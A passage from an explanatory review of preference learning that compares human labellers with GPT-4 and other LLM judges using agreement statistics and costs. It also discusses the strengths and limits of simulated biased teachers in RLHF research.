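The labels that best reproduced the course of training on human labels produced no improvement. The GPT-4 labels were as numerous as the human labels and far more consistent, so sampling error is unlikely to explain their 5-point shortfall. The answers GPT-4 chose probably differed somewhat from those people prefer. However, the gap is only about two standard errors, and the human judges seem to have come from the same small pool as the human labellers, which would favour the model trained on the human labels.

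How that pool was selected may also have raised the agreement figures. The researchers kept the 16 of 34 applicants who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. They later dropped an annotator who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. That person may well have been guessing, but removing people because they disagree with the simulation makes the simulation look more accurate.

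### Language-model judges in 2025 and 2026

Newer language models still match people well on some tasks and badly on others. The studies below report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| Study | Task | Model and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) | Does a response break a given rule? | 0.71 | 0.76 |
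| *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) | Is a suggested design improvement good? | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) | Which research plan is better? | 0.30 | – |

Agreement is highest when the judge applies a stated rule and lowest when experts compare two plans as a whole. The last figure is for a majority vote of three models on 100 cases, with a margin of error of about 0.2. One of the three, Claude 4 Sonnet, matched the experts' majority 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

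The models also erred in different directions. GPT-5.4, which judged design improvements, was too lenient and at first accepted 43% of the suggestions that people rejected. Adding one sentence asking it to be conservative raised kappa from 0.40 to the 0.48 in the table. The judges of research plans were too strict, apparently because they gave less credit for partly meeting a criterion. This strictness can change a ranking. For example, if one plan fully meets four of ten criteria and another partly meets all ten, the second wins 5 to 4 when partly met criteria earn half marks, but the first wins 4 to 0 when they earn nothing. A correction that works for one task could therefore make another worse, and finding the right one requires human labels.

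Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal this kind of error. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier work in which two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. Another study it cites found that a panel of small models from different families tracked people better than one large model did. That would make sense if different families make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

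Even perfect agreement with annotators would show only that the model reproduces their labels. If annotators have no real opinion on some questions, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues, a model that matches their answers to those questions has learned nothing about what they want. The paper recommends testing whether rewording a question changes the answers of both people and models.

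### The case for and against simulation

Simulation provides a known reward and control over the bias, and it also makes large experiments affordable. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for people to judge a single model on 805 instructions. Telling apart two methods whose true win rates differ by 2 percentage points would take nearly six times as many instructions for each. That would cost about $2,800 in total, which few researchers could pay for every variant they try.

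Critics can argue that simulations are so easy to run that they have displaced the human tests they were meant to prepare for. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work from 2012 to 2024 on learning from comparisons, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

Another objection is that researchers simulate the biases that are easy to program. Each of the flawed teachers in the 2021 benchmark needs only a small change to a formula or an extra threshold, and nobody chose them by measuring how people err. Still, a simulated bias can be informative even if it is uncommon in people. If a method fails with a teacher who makes random mistakes 10% of the time, it is unlikely to be safe with people. Success with simulated teachers is much weaker evidence that a method is safe, since people may make mistakes that no simulated teacher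 makes.

Testing biases one at a time can also hide failures. Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, but B gains 0.3 because it is longer and another 0.3 because it sounds more confident. With either bias alone, A still wins, so the learner would pass two separate tests. Together the biases put B ahead by 0.1. Lee and colleagues isolated each flaw to measure its effect, and note that their simulated teachers are easy to combine. It is hard to know which combinations to test, because their number grows quickly with the number of biases and only human data can show which are realistic.

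Simulated biases usually stay constant, while people tire and change their standards. Some simulations allow for a limited kind of change. *RIME* (2024), which reuses the 2021 teachers, has the Equal teacher declare a tie when two clips differ by less than

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

where H is the length of a clip, T the length of a whole attempt and R_avg the machine's current average return. For 50-step clips from 1,000-step attempts, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 4 as the average return grows from 100 to 800. Kharyal and colleagues similarly let their learner merge and add rating classes during training, because people adjust their standards as they see better behaviour. Both changes follow a rule that the programmer chose. To find out whether people's standards shift in that way, someone would have to show the same raters the same clips early and late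 in training.
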